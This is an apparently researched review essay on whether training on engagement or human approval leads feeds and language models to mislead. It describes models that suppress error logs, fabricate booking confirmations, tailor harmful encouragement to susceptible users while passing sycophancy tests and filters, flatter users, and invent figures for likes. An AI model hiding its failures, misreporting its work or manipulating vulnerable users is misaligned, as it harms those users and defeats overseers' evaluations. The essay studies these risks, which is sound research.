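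Experiments on real platforms have since tested whether feeds change people, with mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign to show either more or less partisan hostility. This shifted the volunteers' feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

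Piccardi and colleagues' result suggests that ranking can change users, at least over days, and that a ranking system could exploit this. Neither experiment tested whether a system had learned to change its users because changed users were more profitable. To test this, researchers would have to compare systems trained over shorter and longer horizons on real people, and track the users' preferences separately from their clicks.

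### Reactions that people would rather not have

Much of what looks like manipulation by a feed may happen without any change in the user. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's algorithm in early 2023, in which 806 users rated tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and tweets from a chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer them to the chronological ones. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

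404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a later study of which user reaction was responsible. The researchers surveyed 715 American X users about their values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but replying was the behaviour that conflicted most clearly with people's values. When people reply to argue with a post they dislike, the system shows them more posts like it.

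Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Michael Bernstein, as saying that platforms misread such reactions as a desire for more. The study was observational and surveyed people's values only once, so it can't show that anyone's values changed. The explanation doesn't require them to change, only that the model predicts angry replies accurately and that replies carry a large weight.

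X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed. Bier told users that the reply predictor had been the biggest cause of ragebait and that raising its weight for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but didn't say how X measured this. Bier called the change a "15x boost". According to JOPR, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The change puts more friends' posts above a stranger's provocative post without reducing that post's score.

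Li and Gao see replies more favourably, treating a like or retweet as an instant reaction and a reply or quotation as a thoughtful one. They object that a weighted sum lets instant reactions make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement for those linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4 per cent for those linking to high-credibility sources. In their simulation of X, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. Withholding full amplification until the system predicted enough replies or quotations reduced that exposure.

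Both findings about replies can be true. A dubious link may draw quick retweets and little discussion, while an infuriating opinion draws a long argument. If so, Li and Gao's rule would limit the dubious link but could help the infuriating opinion, because it would count angry replies as thoughtful ones. Their simulation measured the credibility of sources, so the rule's effect on ragebait would need a separate test.

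Engagement can also reward quality and tricks together. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competition between creators who can invest in quality, which users value, and in tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement but make the content worse for the user. Users leave if the tricks outweigh the quality, so a creator who uses more tricks must also offer more quality to keep them. Quality and tricks therefore rise together in the model, and the paper finds the same correlation in Twitter data.

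In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what users consume, because creators who rely less on tricks have less to make up for with quality. This complicates the case for punishing tricks. In some cases in the model, ranking by engagement also leaves users worse off than recommending content at random.

In the model, users weigh the tricks against the quality before deciding whether to stay. With real clickbait, readers often learn that the headline was misleading only after they click. By then, a click-based metric has already counted a success, whereas reading time or return visits would partly reflect readers' disappointment.

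### Attention and escape from scrutiny

The suspicion test separates the two by whether the creator gains when only the chance of a check falls. The creator does gain under both the weight on reports and the removal of posts near the line. The same provocative post scores higher if fewer viewers are likely to report it, and earns more on average if moderators are less likely to find it. Altered spellings on Instagram and coded words on TikTok are evidence that people respond to this incentive, although some people use them to avoid mistaken enforcement.

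Recommender systems can reward ragebait for attracting scrutiny rather than avoiding it. People who reply in anger have noticed what they object to, and X's formula rewarded posts for those replies, as the 2011 bot contest rewarded accusations. Milli and colleagues' audit also concerns attention, since users could say how the tweets made them feel, and so does Facebook's observation that engagement rises as posts near the limit of what is allowed. Avoiding scrutiny becomes relevant only when creators can make a post look milder to the platform than to its audience.

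The simulated recommenders that shifted preferences are harder to classify. Users may never notice their opinions drifting, which makes the influence covert. But the systems received their reward because users were easier to please, and would have received as much if users had known about the shift and kept clicking. The simulations left out users who notice the drift and respond by leaving or marking posts as "not interested". With such users, a slow, unnoticeable shift could bring more reward than an obvious one, and a recommender trained over a long horizon might learn to shift preferences slowly. So far, the evidence of concealment on real feeds concerns the people who post, and nobody has shown that a ranking system learned concealment on its own.

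## Does training on human approval make errors harder to notice?

On social media, the people who write posts do most of the adapting to engagement metrics. A language model trained on approval produces the text that people judge, so training can change how easily they notice its mistakes. Theory predicts that mistakes will become harder to notice when raters see too little of what the model did. The main experiment with human evaluators found a large effect, though part of it probably came from an unusual training set-up.

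### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a chatbot uses tools, much of its work is hidden from the user. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The system observes what happened, but the rater sees only a record of it, such as a log. If two different events leave the same log, the rater has to guess which one occurred. Lang and colleagues assume that raters tend to prefer the log that suggests the better outcome on average, across the events they think could have produced it. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the raters had seen everything, so it trains the system to make its work look as good as possible.

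The difference between how good the work looks and how good it is can go either way. The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

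Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with the best policy, and define two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the favoured policy looks better than the best one, and raters overestimate its work more than they overestimate the best policy's. In overjustification, raters underestimate the favoured policy's work less than the best policy's, but the work is less valuable because the system has given up real value to make a good impression.

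They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less. The proof assumes that the same event always leaves the same record. The result follows almost directly from the equation. Overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for the policy that looks best, so either its overestimation is higher than the best policy's or its underestimation is lower.

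In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install a second package with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. The rater reads only the log. Stopping is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a suppressed failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the rater would object to the suppression if they knew about it. A successful installation appears in the log either way, so the two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails.

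After a suppressed failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped. If the rater thinks such a log hides a failure with probability p, they value it at −p(5 + r), which is −3 when r = 1 and p = 0.5.

| What the agent does | True value | Value the rater estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and fails, with the error in the log | −5 | −5 |
| Tries and fails, with the error suppressed | −6 | −3 |

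Suppressing the error raises the actual loss from 5 points to 6, but the rater thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so the expected loss from the rater's point of view falls to 3. RLHF favours suppression whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). Here r = 1, so the rater would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of a hidden failure before RLHF stopped favouring suppression. If the rater had no objection to suppression itself (r = 0), the rater would have to be certain. When Lang and colleagues trained a simulated agent on simulated ratings, its behaviour changed at exactly the predicted threshold.

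More suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop, but the rater is 90 per cent sure that an empty log hides a failure. The rater then values stopping at −5.4. Trying with normal logging fails nine times in ten, so its average value is −4.5 before counting the successes, which raise it. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks like a cover-up. This is overjustification, and it is harmful for the same reason that penalising innocent conduct is.

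In another of their examples, the agent can install a package quietly or produce a long log that the rater would rather not see. The agent produces the log if the rater is sceptical, but if the rater takes silence to mean success, the agent may install nothing and still earn approval.

Raters don't know how often the system hides failures, and the frequency changes during training. The problem would disappear if they knew the exact frequency and reasoned perfectly from it, because their estimates would then be right on average, even if they were wrong about a particular log.

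A developer can instead tell the learning algorithm what the raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and it led to the best policy in three of them, though in one of those only by luck. In the fourth, the agent kept suppressing errors. Successful installations leave the same log whether or not the agent used the command that suppresses errors, so the algorithm could not learn from any amount of rating data how much the rater would object to that command.

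### A test with human evaluators

The raters in these examples are mathematical, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests in the dataset, 34 on average.

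The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The crude two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

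The team then hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and could read the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, evaluators judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

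| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

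The programming figures suggest that approval rose mainly because evaluators accepted more wrong programs, rather than because all outputs, right or wrong, became more convincing. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. Accepting one more wrong program raises both rates, while accepting one more correct program raises approval but lowers the error rate. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the net gain in approval must therefore have come from wrong programs.

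In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators' errors rose much more than their approval did. By the same reasoning, they must also have rejected more of the correct answers. Their judgments ended up less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators found fewer errors in the trained models' work, though they put at least as much effort into checking it. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Wen and colleagues report that the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The trained coding model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs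 typically failed the first test.

The human approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have made errors harder to notice. When the team trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing scores 50, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. The sleeper agent may have an internal state that distinguishes sabotage from normal work, which a model that has drifted toward programs that pass easy tests may lack.

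### The missing passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes problems that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the study's code when they set out to extend the work. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Carroll also helped to run the flight-booking experiment.

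In both versions of the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could only score how convincing the argument sounded. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o classified 88.6 per cent of the shortened passages in the training set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

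They then corrected the set-up that used the general reward model. Both models now received the whole passage, which required a newer language model (Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2), and the model reasoned before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to improve, while the original decline in accuracy depended on the older model or the original prompt.

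In a response included in the online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws were part of the design. They said the reward model without the passage was meant to represent a person with no time to read a long article, and that many developers outside the largest companies also have to shorten their training texts. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving.

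Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither the missing passages nor the shortened ones. In earlier experiments, judges without access to the full text had other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing for the other answer. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the critique appeared, adds that researchers later cited the study as a natural example of misleading behaviour, apparently unaware of these conditions.

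The reply is partly persuasive. The human evaluators had the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, and at an ordinary reading speed they could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. A reward model that isn't given the passage exaggerates a limitation that real raters have.

But the reply doesn't address the more serious problem that the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer. It could hardly improve honestly, as on the tasks with no legitimate solution in Hochberg's model, so only more convincing arguments could raise its reward. The reading experiments are good evidence that a model in this position becomes more misleading. They can't show what training favours when the model could also earn its reward by being right, and the corrected run suggests that training can then favour accuracy.

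This criticism applies less to the programming result. The training set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun the experiment. The result is still based on ten evaluators and one small model. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

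The corrected run did not include human evaluators, and apparently nobody has repeated that part of the study with a stronger model. The result is hard to predict because a stronger model can solve more problems honestly, but the errors it still makes may be harder for a person to find.

A related experiment found that approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. After training, more than 80 per cent of responses earned the evaluator's top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A reader who checked each sentence of a paltering answer would find nothing false. But the paper counted how often such language appeared, which doesn't establish that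 people became worse at noticing it.

### Approval for agreement

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma, was an early study of this problem. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) summarises it as showing that raters who compare answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies that agreement will then become more common in training wherever it also raises the average reward, and OpenAI's withdrawn update showed how severe this can become in a product. The 2023 paper also tested whether sycophantic answers could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues note that the model in that test had explicit instructions to deceive.

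People might prefer agreement because they enjoy it, or because it gives them no reason to look for mistakes. Either reason would produce the same ratings, but only the second involves avoiding scrutiny.

There is good evidence that people enjoy a chatbot's approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, participants rated the approving chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality and 0.61 points higher for how likely they were to use it again. Those who talked to the approving chatbot also trusted it more, became more convinced that they were right, and were less willing to repair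 the relationship.

The experiment compared approval with condemnation, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The advantage of sycophancy over a balanced answer could be smaller than these figures.

Many participants didn't seem to recognise the approval as flattery, and they often described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 preprint of the same research, people who talked to the approving chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disapproving one. In one of the vignette experiments, where participants read a reply to an imagined conflict, the reply had more influence on those who thought the adviser more objective.

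Flattery can backfire when people notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic or manipulative. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that trust fell slightly when a banner warned users about sycophancy. If people give lower ratings when they recognise flattery, a reward based on those ratings favours agreement that seems like an independent opinion over agreement that is plainly meant to please. No study has yet shown that a model learned this distinction from its ratings.

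### Thumbs-up in conversations that go wrong

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, rather than running an experiment in which researchers choose how the chatbot behaves. They searched for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

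In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and people who wanted to defer to the chatbot may have been satisfied for that reason alone. But these are the ratings a developer would have if it trained on user feedback. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

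Where the risk was false belief, the chatbot usually confirmed what the user had already suggested and seldom made things up. Users mostly asked for confirmation and built on it, and they rarely tested the claims. Where the risk concerned value judgements, users rarely pushed back against the chatbot's verdicts. Agreement seems to have reduced scrutiny, but the figures describe only conversations the researchers had flagged, and people who already wanted confirmation may be less inclined to check, whatever the chatbot says. Transcripts also don't record whether users checked elsewhere.

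In about 50 cases, users sent messages the chatbot had drafted for them and often regretted it, some immediately. In about 50 others, users acted on false beliefs the chatbot had confirmed, and most still held those beliefs. A rating collected a week later might therefore show regret over the messages, but would probably still be favourable where the user never found out that anything was wrong.

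### Does agreement make people check less?

People could reward agreement without liking it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* presents a mathematical model in which users check surprising answers more often than answers close to what they already believe. In this model, a less reliable chatbot loses more from being checked, so its best strategy is to move its answers toward the user's expectations.

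Suppose, in a simpler case, that a question has two possible answers and the user expects one of them. Given the chatbot's information, the other answer is 70 per cent likely to be right. The user checks an expected answer 10 per cent of the time and an unexpected one 60 per cent of the time, and gives a thumbs-down only after finding an error. The expected answer is wrong 70 per cent of the time, so it gets a thumbs-up with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. The unexpected answer is wrong only 30 per cent of the time, but it gets a thumbs-up with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82.

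Training on these ratings would favour agreeing with the user, even though the user doesn't enjoy being agreed with and punishes every error they find. An answer that contradicts the user would earn more approval only if it were more than about 86 per cent likely to be right. If the user checked both kinds of answer equally often, the more accurate answer would always earn more approval.

It is less clear whether real users behave this way. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers against other sources. People who already trusted chatbots more checked less, and this trust was the strongest predictor of checking. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raises trust, so we might expect it to reduce checking too. But existing trust in chatbots depends partly on temperament and experience, and trust gained in one flattering conversation may not have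 the same effect. *The Decision to Verify* also varied how warm the chatbot was, not how much it agreed with users.

| Study | What differed | Approval or trust | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Before and after RLHF | Whether evaluators accepted the output | Time spent and, for programs, tests written |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving chatbot | Quality, trust, intention to return | Not measured |
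| Sharma and colleagues | Flagged or average conversations | Thumbs-up rate | Testing and pushback, within flagged chats only |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Warmth of the chatbot | Existing trust in chatbots | Visits to other sources |

None of these studies varied how much a model agreed with people and then compared how much they checked, so the evidence that people like agreement is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them less vigilant. Only one study measured evaluators' effort before and after a model was trained on approval. The evaluators checked as much as before and still missed more errors, but they were paid to find mistakes and had no stake in the answers.

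How people check a chatbot's answers may matter as much as how often they check. In *The Decision to Verify*, knowing more about chatbots didn't make people check more often, but it made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots were also more favourable toward using AI sources when they checked, which can make the check worthless if the source is sycophantic.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this by asking people to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples. People whose chatbot chose examples that fitted their current guess found the rule less often than people who saw random examples of the true rule, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. A standard GPT model with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess.

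Suppose the rule allows any whole number from 1 to 100, but you think it allows only even numbers, and you give the two possibilities equal odds. If the chatbot shows you five even numbers and you take them for a random sample, each one is twice as likely under your rule as under the real one, so you should become 97 per cent sure of your rule. Every example is true and you reasoned correctly from them, but a real random sample would have only a 1 in 32 chance of containing no odd numbers.

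## What do models learn from users' and audiences' reactions?

A model usually has little information about the paid raters who score its replies. When the reward comes from users, the person who scores a reply also wrote the message it answers, and that message may reveal a lot about them. The model can then learn which replies please which people. Williams and colleagues, who ran the flight-booking experiment, tested this in four settings with simulated users. Most of the evidence from real users comes from companies' accounts of their own products.

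### Training on simulated thumbs

In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed. In the therapy setting, users told a chatbot about a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, and wanted encouragement to continue. In a third setting, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth they asked loaded political questions. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so none was repeated during training.

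In each round of training, the model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, held a conversation of one or two turns with each simulated user. A second language model then rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model assigned to each, so a 70 per cent chance of an 8 and a 30 per cent chance of a 9 gave a reward of 8.3.

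Williams and colleagues labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from replies marked good or bad and doesn't need paired comparisons. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly every case, except on some risky-advice questions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and the political one agreed with users however extreme their views. Gemma-2 models of three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best conversations,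 had similar results but took longer and was less reliable.

Much of this behaviour hid nothing from the user. Someone who wants encouragement to gamble can read every word of the reply that gives it. But a false booking confirmation hid the fact that the booking had not been made, which the user wanted to know.

The risky-advice setting lies somewhere in between. The model learned to omit the drawbacks of, say, smoking, which made users more likely to try it. Simulated users who tried it had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the omission raised the model's ratings by changing what users did.

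When Williams and colleagues moved a model trained only on risky advice to the booking setting, it also lied consistently about bookings, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. Training can therefore produce concealment in situations where the reward never favoured it.

The researchers also asked some trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. One, advising a man with a drug addiction, wrote: "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." This is weak evidence of intent, because the researchers repeatedly asked for the model's motives in their instructions, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply. In the booking setting, models that wrote out their reasoning stopped inventing bookings, but they still didn't mention the error.

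### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people would presumably not approve of a therapist encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users were susceptible, meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model could read notes on each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature can. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

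Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one example, from a version where 10 per cent of users were susceptible, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model urged him to take it when the notes described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot, but when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for staying clean and offered to help him plan his week.

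It may seem surprising that so few users could have this effect. Suppose a harmful reply gains a points of reward with a susceptible user and loses b points with anyone else, and a share s of users are susceptible. A model that treats everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if

s × a > (1 − s) × b.

At s = 0.02, a would have to be more than 49 times b. But a model that can tell the two groups apart gains a points from each susceptible user and loses nothing from the others. The share s then affects only how many examples the model has to learn from.

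The result therefore depends on how clearly users reveal which group they belong to. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, but all users had identical opening situations, so the model could identify the susceptible ones only from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others, so about 79 per cent of its harmful replies went to susceptible users. If only 2 per cent of users had been susceptible, the same behaviour would have sent 7 per cent of the harmful replies to them. Assuming a harmful reply gained as much reward with a susceptible user as it lost with any other user, such replies would have lowered the overall reward, and training should have discouraged them.

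But the clues can be arbitrary. In another version, the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when the notes called users gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. A company that gives its chatbot a long memory of each user may supply many such clues without knowing which ones matter.

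### What tests and filters missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy. In one, the model answers quiz questions that come with remarks such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, to see whether it changes its answer. In the other, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like or dislike. They also measured how often the models completed a sentence with toxic language.

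The trained models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were susceptible, there was no difference. The test questions did not include notes about a dependent user, so the model answered them as it would answer most people.

The tests thus missed the harmful behaviour, but the reward did not depend on test scores, so the behaviour would have been rewarded just as much if the tests had exposed it. Concealment from evaluators was a side effect of treating users differently. A company would create an incentive to conceal the behaviour if it required models to pass the tests, because harmful models would pass only if they confined the behaviour to a few users.

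Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made the sycophancy and toxicity tests more misleading. Scores on these tests improved, but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. A developer relying on the tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data came closer to rewarding concealment, because it affected which examples the model learned from. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the filter, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two gave the judge different instructions for identifying harm. One had it score harm on a five-point scale and removed any conversation that scored above 2. Another counted rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

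The booking filter stopped the false confirmations but missed many attempts to talk users out of booking, even though its input included the tool's error and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Models trained without a filter had also sometimes talked users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, so the filter need not have created the tactic. Removing the false confirmations gave this less noticeable tactic a larger share of the thumbs-up examples, as we would expect from the drift formula.

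The therapy and political filters failed differently. They removed most of the harmful conversations, but models trained on the rest could still become harmful. Suppose a filter rejects replies with harm scores above 2, and users prefer a reply that scores 1.8 to one that scores 1.2. Training the model toward the 1.8 reply can lead it to produce replies that score above 2. If the filter only discards those replies, the model never receives a penalty for them.

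### How realistic were the users?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. It is also unrealistic for trying something harmful to reliably lead to a good time and a better rating. The simulated users rated the conversation immediately, before they could experience consequences such as a missed flight. And since a language model gave the ratings, training may have favored replies that a language model would rate more highly than a person would.

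Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the simulated ratings need only be plausible for a small minority of users, because the model learned to target susceptible users even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total. They also point to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which human evaluators missed more of a model's errors after the model was trained. In their view, misleading evaluators should be harder than misleading users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator.

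This reply is most convincing for bookings. No user can see an error on the company's server, so the result doesn't depend on a gullible minority. Users do have to give a thumbs-up before they check for a ticket, which seems likely enough when the chatbot says that everything is done. In the therapy setting, the argument from the 2 per cent result requires a minority of users who reward harmful encouragement and are easy for the model to identify. The study by Wen and colleagues offers some support from human evaluators, but much of its effect in the reading task came from a flawed set-up.

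Longer conversations would give users more time to discover a deception, but they would also give the model more time to influence users. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the experiment doesn't show that longer conversations are safe.

### An audience that could not check

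Companies and campaigns also compete for the attention of people who never talk to the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write social media posts, sales pitches and campaign speeches for simulated audiences. For the social media task, each model wrote pairs of posts about news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.

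The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read the two posts, gave its thoughts and chose one to like. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the post that most characters liked. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts about the posts.

El and Zou report that after Qwen was trained with text feedback, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The engagement gain means that the audience preferred the trained model's post to the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024 articles.

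After the same training, Llama also wrote posts that the audience preferred, but the share with disinformation fell instead of rising. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Model and audience | Preferred over the original model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
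| Qwen, biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The "before" figures come from untrained models, whose posts can't depend on the audience that later judges them. Qwen's two baselines should therefore match, except for chance and any difference in the articles, but one is 1.66 per cent and the other is 2.70 per cent. The rise to 4.79 per cent is about 120 per cent when measured from their average, which is still large. Even after training, Qwen's rate was lower than Llama's before or after training.

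The experiment also defined "disinformation" narrowly. GPT-4o checked whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the instructions for writing it, which included the article. This check would miss an invented quotation and flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 18 of the 20 social media posts compared, but that sample is too small to establish its accuracy when the measured rates are between 2 and 8 per cent.

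The audience had almost no way to detect an invented number, because each character saw the two posts without the article. At best, GPT-4o-mini might have remembered the event or noticed that the posts gave different figures. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A reader who saw only the post would have no reason to doubt it. The characters also couldn't report a post or stop following its author, so a character that suspected a post could only like the other one instead.

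The audience could rarely check a figure, so making invented information harder to notice would have done little to increase a model's reward. El and Zou's results suggest that competing for likes can make some models less accurate when nobody checks, but the results can't show whether the reward favoured errors that were hard to spot. Testing that would require some of the audience to read the article too. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented information because they can draw on outside knowledge.

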